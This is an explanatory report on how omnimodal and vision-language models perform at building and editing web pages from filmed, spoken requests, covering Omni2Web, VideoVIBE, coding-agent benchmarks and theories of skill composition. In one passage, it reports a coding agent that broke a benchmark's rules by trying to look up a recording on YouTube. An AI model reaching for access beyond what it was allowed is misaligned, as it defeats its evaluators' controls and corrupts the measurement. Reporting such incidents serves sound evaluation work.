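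VideoVIBE tests how well models judge web pages. A model gets a recording of a faulty page, the page's code, and a multiple-choice question about what went wrong. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 64.54 across twelve kinds of fault. Xu, Zhou and colleagues raised this to 71.72 with V2Lens, a system in which several agents check the first diagnosis against the code and individual frames, and change it only if an independent reviewer agrees.

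The single models did best on features that don't work, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 90% of the time. On controls that lead to the wrong place, no single model got much more than half right. If the verifiers in the rebuilding tests have the same weakness, they catch dead buttons more reliably than buttons that lead to the wrong place, and the functional scores are somewhat too high. The models in VideoVIBE were also told that something was wrong, whereas a verifier has to detect the fault without being told.

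### Sketches

All of these recordings show a finished page in a browser, not a drawing held up to a camera as in eWeek's account of Qwen3.5-Omni. Wu and colleagues list a 2024 benchmark, Sketch2Code, that tests whether models can write a page from a hand-drawn sketch, but it uses still images rather than video.

Filming a sketch probably adds less difficulty than filming a web page in use, because the drawing doesn't change and one sharp frame shows all of it. A model's score on still sketches, lowered somewhat for glare, tilted paper or a hand in the way, would be a reasonable first estimate of its score on filmed ones. It would not predict how well the model handles spoken requests for changes, which the user in that account made next.

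## How well can models act on speech and pointing in a recording?

Unlike the web-page rebuilding tests, Omni2Web includes both speech and Qwen3.5-Omni, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of the Qwen team's claim, although it covers edits to existing pages and not new programs. Han and colleagues, who published it in September 2026, have ties to Alibaba, and two of them, Jin Xu and Yunfei Chu, also co-wrote the Qwen2.5-Omni technical report. The people who designed the tasks and scoring therefore have an interest in how Alibaba's model does. They did publish a poor result for it on one of the three tasks, which is some reassurance.

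### Fifteen requests in two minutes

Fifteen paid annotators scripted changes to 129 synthetic pages from WebVR, then recorded themselves asking for those changes aloud while pointing with the cursor. The 918 recordings, about half in Chinese and half in English, contain 13,907 edit steps, such as moving or swapping blocks, changing colours, replacing pictures and rewriting text. The median recording lasts 128 seconds and the average one has about 15 steps, or roughly one every eight seconds. In every recording, the speaker changes their mind one to three times, for example by undoing an earlier step.

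The team tested whether a model could identify the targets without watching the video. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the transcript and the page's source code, and asked which part of the page each step referred to. It identified fewer than a fifth of the targets in 481 of the 918 recordings. In 207 recordings it identified at least half, so a model can partly succeed on those by guessing from the text.

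Each model does both direct editing and instruction recovery with these recordings. In instruction recovery, the model doesn't get the source code, and it lists each change to make and the part of the page to change. The third test evaluates the page that a fixed executor, DeepSeek-v4-pro, produces from that list and the source code.

To score instruction recovery, a judge model compares the model's list with a list of reference instructions based on the annotators' notes. Targets and changes each get a score, equal to twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists, and the final score is the average of the two. If a model lists 15 steps for a recording that has 15, and gets 7 targets and 8 changes right, it scores 14/30 for targets and 16/30 for changes, which averages to 50%. Adding wrong guesses lowers the score because it makes the list longer.

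### The model that listens best edits badly

The first and last columns below both show the edit fidelity score, so they can be compared. The middle column shows the instruction recovery score.

| Model | Type | Direct editing | Instruction recovery | Recovered instructions with the executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Omnimodal | 51.17 | 47.46 | 49.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Vision-language | 47.37 | 48.91 | 47.07 |
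| GPT-5.6 Sol | Vision-language | 42.86 | 48.34 | 46.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | Vision-language | 41.45 | 40.83 | 38.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Omnimodal | 34.08 | 43.19 | 45.53 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Omnimodal | 29.56 | 49.14 | 51.08 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | Omnimodal | 28.33 | 46.52 | 47.42 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Omnimodal | 16.64 | 5.00 | 17.59 |
| Reference instructions | | | | 89.69 |

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores highest on instruction recovery, at 49.14. In direct editing it scores only 29.56, compared with 51.17 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When DeepSeek-v4-pro carries out the instructions that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus recovered, the score is 51.08, the best in that column.

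So Plus does 21.5 points worse alone than with a separate coder. Seed2.0 Lite, from ByteDance, shows nearly the same pattern. But Gemini 3.5 Flash does slightly better alone, so the pattern doesn't hold for omnimodal models in general. Of the 15 models that completed both tests, six did clearly better with the separate coder, two did clearly worse, and the differences for the other seven were too small to be conclusive.

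The executor scores 89.69 when given the reference instructions. Plus and its executor together fall 49 points short of a perfect score, so about 10 of those points are the executor's own shortfall, and the other 39 come from what Plus missed or misunderstood in the recording. The best recovery score is also only half of the maximum. Pairing Plus with a good coder makes up for its weakness at editing, but not for the steps it didn't understand.

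### Twenty points for doing nothing

The edit fidelity score (EFS) has four parts, each out of 100. *G* is the share of steps where the model changed the right part of the page, *E* is the share of requested edits it carried out, *N* is a score for leaving the rest of the page undamaged, and *R* is the share of revisions it handled correctly.

EFS = 0.10*G* + 0.50*E* + 0.20*N* + 0.20*R*

For direct editing by Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, this gives:

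0.10 × 20.79 + 0.50 × 11.86 + 0.20 × 75.46 + 0.20 × 32.28 = 2.08 + 5.93 + 15.09 + 6.46 = 29.56

About 15 of the 29.56 points come from leaving the page undamaged. Because Plus carried out only about one requested edit in eight, it had few chances to break anything. With the executor, the share of edits carried out rises to 41.72% and the no-damage score falls to 53.06, mostly because more of the page is being changed.

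An unedited page gets full marks for *N*, which gives it 20 points. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scored lower than it would have by returning the source code unchanged. If an unedited page counts as 0 and a perfect edit as 100, Plus scores about 12 in direct editing, Gemini 3.5 Flash 39, Plus with the executor also 39, and the reference instructions 87. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking, but it makes Plus without the executor look much worse.

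A model that leaves the page untouched may score more than 20 points, because when the speaker asks for a change and then cancels it, the correct final page can be the original one, and a judge may credit the model for a revision it never made. Nemotron carried out almost no edits, but on a sample of 300 recordings it scored 75.22 for revisions with GPT-5.5 as judge and 9.44 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.5 as judge, an untouched page might score around 35 points.

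The damage score also depends on how many changes a model makes. Each unwanted change carries a penalty of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30, depending on how serious it is. The score is 1 minus the total penalty divided by 0.15 times the number of changes on the page (or by 1, if that is larger). One lost section, at 0.30, reduces *N* to 70 on a page with a handful of changes, but only to 95 on a page with 40. That seems reasonable for comparing models that make a similar number of changes. But a model that does more damage than another can still score higher if it makes enough other changes.

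Han and colleagues recalculated the scores with 156 combinations of weights and damage settings. Gemini 3.5 Flash always came first in direct editing. One combination that put more weight on damage moved Qwen3.8-27B from thirteenth place to fifth, although the model had carried out under 8% of the edits.

### Why is direct editing so much worse?

Gemini 3.5 Flash got both the target and the edit right in 42.59% of the scored steps. In another 16.68%, it changed the right part of the page in the wrong way. In the remaining steps, about 41% and more than twice as many, it mostly got no credit for the target. The paper nevertheless concludes that carrying out edits is the main bottleneck.

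The model may have understood the pointing in some of those steps, because a step that it skipped also counts as a missed target. For example, Plus has a target score of 20.79 when it edits the page itself and 61.39 when the executor works from its instructions. The recording is the same both times, so Plus could evidently identify many of the targets that it didn't edit.

Part of the explanation is that Plus is a weak programmer. On a sample of 300 recordings, the team gave the reference instructions to both Plus and DeepSeek-v4-pro. Plus scored 67.43 and DeepSeek scored 89.35. When the models instead used the instructions that Plus had recovered, Plus scored 45.20 and DeepSeek scored 50.32.

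The paper gives no direct-editing score for those 300 recordings. If that score was close to the overall figure of 29.56, writing the instructions down first added about 15 points to Plus's score, and using an executor that was better at programming added only about 5 more. Most of the executor's apparent benefit would then come from splitting the job into two steps, which a single model can do by itself.

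Splitting the job may help for at least two reasons. First, it lets Plus write down what each "this" and "there" refers to before it starts on the code. The prompt for direct editing tells the model not to explain, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* classes Plus as an instruct model, a type that usually answers without reasoning at length first. Plus therefore had to work out fifteen or so of these references while writing a whole page of code. Second, splitting means that the recording no longer takes up context when the model writes the code. To separate the two explanations, Plus could be asked to write its list and then the page in a single answer, with the recording still in context. If the score rises to about 45, the gain comes mainly from writing the list first.

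The executor improved results on all 12 kinds of edit. When editing directly, Plus got both the target and the change right for 18% of colour changes and under 2% of moves. With the executor, it got both right for 61% of colour changes and 24% of moves. Moves were the hardest kind of edit for the models as a group on all three tests, possibly because the model has to identify a destination, which is often a gap between two other things.

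### What the soundtrack adds

Han and colleagues gave two omnimodal models the same requests in three forms.

| Model | Input | Direct editing | Instruction recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Transcript only | 32.76 | 18.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Silent video and transcript | 34.37 | 38.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Video with sound | 51.17 | 47.46 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Transcript only | 23.59 | 28.65 |
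| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Silent video and transcript | 22.43 | 32.58 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Video with sound | 29.56 | 49.14 |

The recording helps Plus almost entirely with where to make a change. When Plus recovered instructions from the transcript alone, it scored 8.46 for targets, compared with 49.99 from the full recording, but it described the changes just as well (48.85 against 48.29). The transcript-only results rule out the possibility that these models were just following the words and ignoring the picture.

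Plus scored 16.6 points lower in instruction recovery when given silent video and a transcript instead of the full recording, even though the pictures and words were the same. The silent video and transcript don't link each phrase to the cursor position at that moment, which could explain the drop. Another possible explanation is that Plus handles ordinary video with sound better than an unusual combination of silent video and typed text.

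The team's next control addresses this by keeping the videos in their normal form and moving the sound five seconds earlier or later, with the cut-off end wrapped around to the other side. Every word and frame was still there. On 300 recordings, the instruction recovery score fell by 13.73 points for Plus (95% interval 11.54 to 16.00) and by 11.65 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (9.37 to 13.92). Scores for targets fell about three times as much as scores for changes. Five seconds is more than half the length of an average step, so many uses of "this" would have been heard while the cursor was on something else.

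Plus scored 34.66 with the sound shifted, close to its 32.58 with silent video and a transcript. The samples differ, but the scores suggest that most of what the soundtrack adds beyond its words comes from its timing.

The omnimodal models had to work out the words from the audio. The vision-language models got a transcript that annotators had typed by hand, with one line per step in the right order, which gave them the correct words and the number of steps but not the times. The main results therefore compare models that had the timing with models that had perfect words, and neither group's input was better in every way.

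Han and colleagues also added a start and end time to each line of the transcript given to the vision-language models. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 48.89 to 57.65 in instruction recovery, and Grok 4.6 rose from 40.47 to 55.45. Both beat the best omnimodal model, Plus, by at least 7 points. On the same 300 recordings, Plus scored 48.39 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47.65. The vision-language models' scores are inflated because the words were typed by hand, and a speech recogniser would make some mistakes. Still, a model apparently doesn't need to process sound itself to follow speech and pointing, as long as it is given the speaker's words and their timing.

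### How much to trust the scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the main results, and a Google model came first in direct editing. To check for favouritism, the team had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro re-mark the direct edits of six models on 300 recordings. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first with every judge, so its lead does not depend on a judge from the same company. The absolute scores depend more on the judge. On that sample, Plus got 32.35 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34.01 from DeepSeek-v4-pro and 39.31 from GPT-5.5. Nearly all of this variation came from revisions.

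The team also had a human evaluator, apparently just one person, mark 50 edited pages and 50 instruction lists without seeing the automatic judge's decisions. The evaluator and the judge agreed on about 76% of individual decisions about targets and edits and about 81% of those about recovered instructions. Their scores for whole outputs had correlations of 0.84 or higher. The judge scored edits 10.65 points lower than the evaluator did and instruction recovery 9.38 points lower, so the true figures may be somewhat higher than the published ones. For revisions the correlation was only 0.36, which is consistent with the disagreement between the judge models.

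The human check used only one evaluator, so it can't show how often two people would have disagreed. It also left out the damage score, which accounts for half of the points Plus earned in direct editing.

Recordings of the same page share its layout, so 918 recordings provide less evidence than 918 independent tests would. The team accounted for this by recalculating the scores 10,000 times, each time using 129 pages drawn at random with repeats allowed. Gemini 3.5 Flash led direct editing in 99.99% of the draws and Plus led with the executor in 98.63%, so a few unusual pages can't explain either result. In instruction recovery, Plus led in only 55.67% of the draws, and two alternative scoring formulas put Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash ahead of it, so Plus is more accurately described as sharing first place. Resampling can't show whether these results would hold on real websites, because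 every page came from the same synthetic collection.

### Coding agents that take the recording apart

The timestamp experiment suggests a more radical alternative, doing without an omnimodal model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions about audio and video in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*. They put the media files in a folder on an isolated computer and gave a coding agent the question and the file paths. The underlying models can process text and usually images, but not sound or video, so the agent has to extract frames with ffmpeg, transcribe speech with a recogniser such as Whisper, and write any other scripts it needs.

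One question required the agent to find the distance between two places, one shown in a photograph of a campus sign and the other described in an audio guide to a sports facility. The agent identified the sign as Baylor University's, but its first speech recogniser failed to transcribe the audio. The agent then broke the rules of the test by trying to look up the recording on YouTube. After that, it installed Whisper and got a usable transcript, which named a gym in Plano, Texas. It calculated a distance of 168.84 kilometres, and the correct answer was 169.

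Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on four benchmarks. The table shows results for two omnimodal models and for Codex with GPT-5.4 at its two highest levels of reasoning effort. In the last column, the agent could not view images.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | GPT-5.4, highest effort | GPT-5.4, high effort | GPT-5.4, high effort, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
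| OmniGAIA (research questions) | 66.1 | 38.7 | 75.0 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| SocialOmni, level 1 (people and social cues) | 90.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| LVOmniBench (long recordings) | 69.0 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 |
| VideoZeroBench (difficult video questions) | 17.6 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 19.0 |

The agent beat the best omnimodal model on OmniGAIA and VideoZeroBench but scored lower on the other two benchmarks. It also used far fewer input tokens on average, because it processed only the parts of a recording it selected as relevant. On OmniGAIA, its score rose from 55.0 at the lowest effort setting to 75.0 at the highest.

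OmniGAIA is weaker evidence about seeing and hearing than you might expect from its name. The agent scored slightly higher on it when it couldn't view images. The agent could also search the web, and for three of the four agents whose errors the team analysed, the most common cause was a wrong or missing fact rather than a misread recording. LVOmniBench tests vision more directly, since removing images lowered the agent's score by 17 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads that benchmark by a wide margin.

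The scores for Plus also depend on the test conditions. Its OmniGAIA score here is 38.7, while the Qwen team reported 57.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in the two sources differ by less than 3 points, so some detail of the setup evidently affected Plus in particular. Even at 57.2, Plus would be well behind the best agent.

For SocialOmni and LVOmniBench, the team used only the first 100 examples per level. With 100 questions, the margin of error is up to about 10 points either way, so small differences in those rows are not meaningful. Some Claude results are missing because the team ran short of API credits.

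None of the four benchmarks requires code, but Chen and colleagues built a separate test, TerminalBench-O, in which the agent has to produce files. One of its 50 tasks is to cut a highlights reel from a 90-minute football match, given a player's shirt number. Agents that answer questions about a recording well can still struggle to make something from it. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 24% of the tasks, although its average score was about 70%. A pass requires a score of at least 70%, and every output must meet strict format rules, so many failures were probably partial successes.

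### Is one omnimodal model needed?

The best single model and the best two-model pipeline score about the same at editing a page from a recording, at 51.17 and 51.08. So a single omnimodal model is not inherently worse at the task, but there is no sign yet that it is better. Qwen3.5-Omni needs some orchestration on this task, although the Qwen team presented its lack of "external orchestration" as an advantage.

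A pipeline also lets the user check a list of fifteen instructions, and correct "the second card" to "the third card", before any code changes. With direct editing, they have to find the mistake in the finished page. But the executor has only the list to work from, and some requests are hard to put into words, such as a wave of the cursor to show how a picture should glide across the page. Omni2Web doesn't test such requests, so it may understate what a single model could gain from having the recording available while it writes the code.

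A single model has a speed advantage in live conversation. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a theoretical delay of 0.65 seconds before Plus starts to answer a video request aloud. On LVOmniBench, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort made 42 tool calls per question on average. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to files that are complete before the agent starts, which excludes live streams.

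Neither study tested a coding agent on Omni2Web. An agent could transcribe the speech with timestamps, extract a frame from each moment the speaker says "this", edit the code, and check the page in a browser. The agents' weak results on SocialOmni are a reason to doubt that this would work well, since Chen and colleagues think that tests of fine timing between sound and picture favour omnimodal models. But given only one frame a second and a timestamped transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 beat every omnimodal model at recovering instructions. An agent with a speech recogniser could make a rougher version of that transcript itself.

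## How could the ability arise without training on the task?

The simplest explanation for an unplanned ability is that the developers trained the model on every part of a task and the model combined the parts without further training (the composition hypothesis). For Qwen3.5-Omni, this would mean that the Qwen team trained the model to follow speech, interpret pictures and write code, and did not need to train it on all three together. How plausible this is depends on how the model processes a request and what each stage of training could have added.

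### One request, from camera to code

Suppose someone films a drawing of a web page for five seconds and says "make this a page".

The audio encoder turns the five seconds of sound into about 31 tokens. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes training this encoder from scratch on 40 million hours of sound, paired with text generated by the speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR. During training, a second network had to produce the text from the encoder's output, so the encoder learned to keep information that helps recover the words.

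The vision encoder, taken from Qwen3.5, also turns the frames into tokens. Besides the written timestamps, every token gets a time position, counted in steps of 160 milliseconds, and picture tokens also get a row and a column. The spoken word "this" and the frame on screen at that moment therefore get nearly the same time position. This helps with pointing but hardly matters for the sketch, which stays in view throughout.

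The combined sequence goes to the Thinker, the system's core language model, which writes the web page as text. A second component, the Talker, turns the Thinker's output into speech and has no role in writing the code.

The Thinker writes the code whether the request arrives as text, sound or images, and only the input tokens differ. If the tokens for a spoken request have roughly the same effect inside the Thinker as the tokens for a typed one, the Thinker can use whatever it learned about coding from text to answer the spoken request. A system with a separate network for each kind of input could not reuse that learning in this way.

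### What each training stage could add

Qwen3.5-Omni started from pretrained weights that probably already gave it some ability to turn pictures into code, so its own training mainly had to add sound. Vision-language models from the Qwen3.5 family can rebuild web pages from silent recordings, though not very well. Those models had been through their own post-training, so their results don't show exactly what Qwen3.5-Omni could do at the start.

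The first stage fitted the encoders to the fixed language model using sound-text pairs and image-text pairs. Sound and images were therefore connected only through text at this point.

In the second stage, the team trained all the parts together. The table compares the amount of each kind of data, in trillions of tokens, with the figures from the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

| Data | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni | Share for Qwen3.5-Omni |
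|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.57 | 0.92 | 21% |
| Audio | 0.77 | 1.99 | 46% |
| Images | 0.82 | 0.95 | 22% |
| Video without sound | 0.05 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Video with sound | 0.05 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Sum | 2.26 | 4.29 | |

(The team gives the totals as about 2 trillion and about 4 trillion, slightly less than the sums.)

Video with sound is the only category in which the model could learn how speech and pictures relate in time. It grew almost sixfold from one model to the next but is still a small part of the total. Most of the team's "more than 100 million hours of audio-visual data" had no pictures, unless the last stage of pretraining added an enormous amount of video with sound. At 6.25 tokens a second, the 1.99 trillion audio tokens are about 88 million hours of sound. The 0.29 trillion tokens of video with sound can't be more than 13 million hours, and the true figure must be far lower because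 frames take up most of those tokens.

That last stage raised the maximum length of a training example from 32,768 tokens to 262,144. A two-minute recording plus the source code of a page may well need the extra length, though a five-second sketch doesn't.

The team lists no post-training teacher that specializes in sound and pictures together. The coding teacher is the obvious source of the model's final programming skill. The vision teacher may have produced examples of code written from screenshots, but the team doesn't list its tasks. The reinforcement learning at the end probably did little to improve the first version of a page, though its focus on long conversations would help with follow-up requests such as "make the buttons larger".

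### Learning to treat speech like typing

The stage that came closest to training the model for the task was a round of what the team calls on-policy distillation. It used the model's answers to typed requests as targets for the same requests spoken aloud.

If one of those requests was "write a Snake game in Python", the target was a working Snake game, and the team was directly training the model to code from speech. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't list the requests. It describes the gap between typed and spoken requests as largest in dialogue, so most may have been ordinary conversation. But coding requests would have been easy to include. In *CORD* (2026), which covers a similar method, the researchers made the spoken versions by running written instructions through a speech synthesiser, which works as well for a programming problem as for any other text.

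This stage would make coding from speech more likely even if no request involved code. It trains the model to respond to a spoken sentence as it would to the written one, and a model that learns this well should also do so on topics that were missing from the examples. This also applies to requests that include pictures. If the model can already turn a sketch and a typed "make this a page" into code, it only has to treat the spoken words as equivalent to the typed ones.

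The name "on-policy distillation" usually means something slightly different. In the standard version, the student model writes its own answer and the teacher scores each token. *X-OPD* (2026) gives the score for a student that receives speech *S* and a teacher that receives the matching text *T*:

score = log P(teacher's next token | *T*, answer so far) − log P(student's next token | *S*, answer so far)

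Both probabilities are for the token that the student chose. If the teacher gives it a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is about −1.1 and training makes the token less likely. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) uses this kind of scoring and specifies that the teacher doesn't supply a finished answer. The Qwen3.5-Omni team describes using finished answers as targets, which *CORD* calls supervised fine-tuning and treats as a baseline. Those answers come from the model itself, which may be why the team calls the method on-policy.

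The difference could matter for code because a model that trains only on finished answers gets little practice at continuing after its own mistakes, and the code for a web page is long enough to contain several. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) points out that scoring the student's own answers teaches it at the points it actually reaches.

Either version works only when the written request contains everything the model needs. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* makes an exception for tasks that depend on emotion or background sound, because a transcript leaves these out. Pointing raises the same problem. Without the cursor positions, the model can't tell what "move this below that" refers to, so its response to the written request is a poor training target for the spoken one. On-policy distillation could explain the sketch demonstration quite well, but the model must have learned to follow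 a cursor in some other way, most likely from video with sound.

### Why new combinations are not surprising in theory

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that language models should learn skill combinations they have never encountered. Arora and Goyal assume that understanding a short piece of text takes a few skills drawn at random from a long list. For example, to understand "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow a causal link and know something about demonstrations. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that need that skill. Its competence at a combination is the share it answers correctly on texts that need all the skills in the combination.

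They then rely on scaling laws, which use formulas fitted to experiments to predict a model's average prediction error from its size and amount of training data. Part of that error is unavoidable because people choose their words unpredictably. The rest roughly halves each time developers make both the model and its training data ten times larger.

The central step in the proof is to join pieces of text in pairs. A joined piece needs twice as many skills and is up to twice as likely to contain a mistake. If a tenfold scale-up halves the rate of mistakes, it offsets this doubling, so the larger model has the same guaranteed competence at pairs of skills as the smaller one had at single skills. Another tenfold scale-up extends the guarantee to combinations of four.

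Training can't have covered all those combinations. A list of 10,000 skills gives about 420 trillion combinations of four. If a model could handle even a tenth of them, that would be about 42 trillion combinations, ten times the number of tokens in the second stage of Qwen3.5-Omni's pretraining.

Arora and Goyal think their framework could apply to images and code as well as text. But it assumes that skills mix at random, and in Qwen3.5-Omni's data they surely don't, because speech mostly appears with transcripts and conversation, and code mostly appears with text. They also say that their measure of competence doesn't cover test material from a different distribution than the training material. Spoken requests for code from a sketch may be such a case if they were absent from training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that theories of this kind leave open what the basic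 skills are and how models combine them in practice.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) contains an assumption that fits Qwen3.5-Omni better. If the training data combine skill A with skill B often enough, and B with C, the model can combine A with C. For Qwen3.5-Omni, A is understanding speech, B is understanding text and C is writing code. Its first stage of pretraining connects sound and pictures to text, so text could link skills that never appeared together. This assumption needs experimental support.

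### What experiments show about combining skills

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues tested composition using training data they fully controlled. They trained small diffusion models, a type of image generator, on 5,000 pictures of simple shapes. Each picture showed either a large red circle or a shape that differed from it in one property (shape, colour or size). They then asked the models for small blue triangles, which were not in the training data.

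The models learned to draw new combinations close to the training pictures after about 20 passes through the data, and small blue triangles, quite suddenly, after about 40. Colour was the last property they learned to control, which delayed their success with the combination. The score for a picture is the product of its scores for shape, size and colour. With shape and size at 95% and colour at 10%, the product is 9%. When colour reaches 90%, the product jumps to 81%, although the models learned nothing about combining properties in between.

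Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula. If a model has a probability *p* of learning each basic skill in any training step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all *n* skills after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, the chance of having a single skill is 64% after 20 steps and 95% after 60. For a task that needs three skills, the chance of having all three rises from 26% to 87%. This suggests that a large improvement in one weak component, such as following spoken requests, could have let Qwen3.5-Omni write code from video without any training on the whole task.

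Composition also failed in one of the experiments. Okawa and colleagues used training pictures in which one element of the instruction appeared only with small triangles. The models learned to associate that element with small triangles and drew triangles even when the instruction called for circles. Further training on the missing combinations didn't fix the problem and could make the models forget what they had learned. An omnimodal model could fail in a similar way if every spoken question about a picture in its training data called for a description. It might learn to describe pictures whenever someone speaks, even when they ask for code.

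Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, and their findings only partly held when they repeated the work on photographs of faces. Evidence from larger models is also mixed. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune, 2025) tested multimodal models on straightforward tasks that combine skills from two modalities. Every model did worse than its separate skills would allow. Telling the models to work through the skills step by step reduced the gap, as did extra training, but neither closed it. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus has a similar weakness when editing pages, and does much better if it writes down the instructions before it writes the code.

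### How much visual skill comes from text?

The composition hypothesis holds only if skills learned in one modality work in another. Han, Tong and colleagues at Meta and the University of Oxford tested this on a large scale in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025). They trained language models on text alone, attached a vision encoder to each, gave them all the same modest amount of training on images, and compared their answers to questions about pictures. Any difference between the models had to come from the text.

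Models trained on code, mathematics or academic writing were among the best at tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations. Increasing the share of text that involves reasoning, including code, in mixed training data improved the results until that share reached about 75%. Text that describes how things look helped at first, but adding more soon made no difference. Reasoning text helped with three different vision encoders, which suggests that the benefit came from the language model. Skills such as reading text in an image depended more on the encoder and the image training.

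This supports the idea that learning to program helps a model reason about what it sees, since web code describes many spatial relations, such as one box inside another or three columns side by side. But the differences were often small. In a search over mixtures of reasoning text and visual description, average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the researchers used one fixed random seed, so some of the finer rankings may be noise. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and answered questions, and none had to write a web page.

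Han, Tong and colleagues connect their results to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper. The hypothesis is that as models grow and train on more varied data, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model trains on text and another on images. Researchers can test this with captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the 20 others that a vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption using a language model, then count how many items appear in both lists.

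If the hypothesis is right, an encoder needs to learn only a fairly simple mapping before a drawn button and the word "button" have similar effects in the language model. That would help explain why a relatively short alignment stage can be enough. But matching neighbours among captioned pictures mostly shows agreement about what the pictures contain. It is much weaker evidence that a model can place a button in the right corner, or tell which button the cursor was on when someone said "this".

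*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it uses earlier models from the Qwen-Omni series. After extra reasoning training on text alone, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reasoned better about sound and video. Its average score was 2.02 points higher than with full training on audio-visual examples. Text training also helped a smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model and the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B. So these models can apply a skill trained through text to recordings. Text training also weakened perception somewhat, but further training on a smaller set of audio-visual examples could limit this loss.

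### What might joint training add?

The rival hypothesis is that training on sound and pictures together gives the model something that none of the separate skills provide. The text-only reasoning experiments can't rule this out, because all the models in them had already been trained jointly. That joint training may have built the connections that the text training later used.

*Ola* (2025), a paper on an earlier omnimodal model, argues for something like the rival hypothesis. It describes using video as a bridge between sound and vision, because a video's soundtrack and frames carry closely related information, and reports that learning the two together can give surprising gains. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* makes a similar argument. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored between 0.4 and 2.8 points higher than its vision-language relative, Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, on each of the report's six video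 tests, and the report says this suggests that joint training on video and audio is effective. But Qwen3.5-Omni also trained on hundreds of billions of extra tokens of video, which could explain gains of that size without any contribution from the sound.

Timing is the strongest candidate for something that only joint training adds. In the Omni2Web tests, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus clearly relied on the match between words and frames, but two vision-language models did even better with a timestamped transcript. Qwen3.5-Omni may have learned to use timing through joint training, but text can evidently carry the same information.

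*Training-Free Speech-Centric Omni Understanding with Frozen VLMs* (2026) extends this to 56 benchmarks. The researchers gave several unchanged vision-language models timestamped transcripts from Whisper and compared each with a matching omnimodal model. The unchanged models were competitive at understanding audio and video together, and generally better at coding. This supports composition, since joint training wasn't necessary for most of what the benchmarks measure. But the researchers didn't test writing code from video, and a pipeline that works without joint training can't show how an omnimodal model gained the same ability.

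### An experiment that could separate the two

A developer could test the hypotheses by training two models from the same Qwen3.5 weights. The first would get the normal training. The second would get the same recordings, but with each video's picture and sound split into separate examples. Its post-training would also leave out requests that combine speech with pictures.

The developer would first have to check that the two models were equally good at the parts of the task, such as solving spoken coding problems and building a page from a sketch with a typed request. Otherwise, a difference on the whole task might only mean that one model was better at recognising speech. The developer would then give both models the filmed sketch with the spoken request. They should do about equally well if composition is enough, but the second model should do clearly worse if joint training adds something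 essential.

The result could easily differ between tasks. The evidence so far suggests that the second model would succeed with the sketch, where the words and the picture each make sense alone, but do poorly with a moving cursor. The comparison is also worth repeating without coding requests in the on-policy distillation, to find out how much of the ability comes from that stage.

Narrated programming tutorials are also videos with sound, so splitting them would remove possible examples of the task itself along with general training on sound and images together. The developer would therefore have to filter such tutorials out of both models' training data. None of the studies above includes this experiment. Training at the scale of Qwen3.5-Omni would be very expensive, but *Ola* started from a language model with only 7 billion parameters, so a smaller group could try a reduced version.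 However, models of that size might write such poor code that no difference would be visible.

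## Was the task really absent from the training data?

Combining separate skills may explain an unplanned ability, but a simpler explanation is that the training data contained examples of the whole task. According to press reports, the Qwen team did not specifically train Qwen3.5-Omni to write code from video. This may not rule out the simpler explanation, because "not specifically trained" can mean at least four things.

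| What the developers might mean | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| They built no dataset for the task | A collection of filmed, spoken requests paired with finished code |
| They gave no reward for it | Reinforcement learning that scored code written from recordings |
| They trained on nothing closely related | Screenshots paired with the code that produces them |
| The raw data contained no examples | Programming lessons that happened to be among the videos |

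Developers know whether they built a dataset or set a reward for a task, but they are much less likely to know everything in a collection of several trillion tokens.

### What the Qwen team's words support

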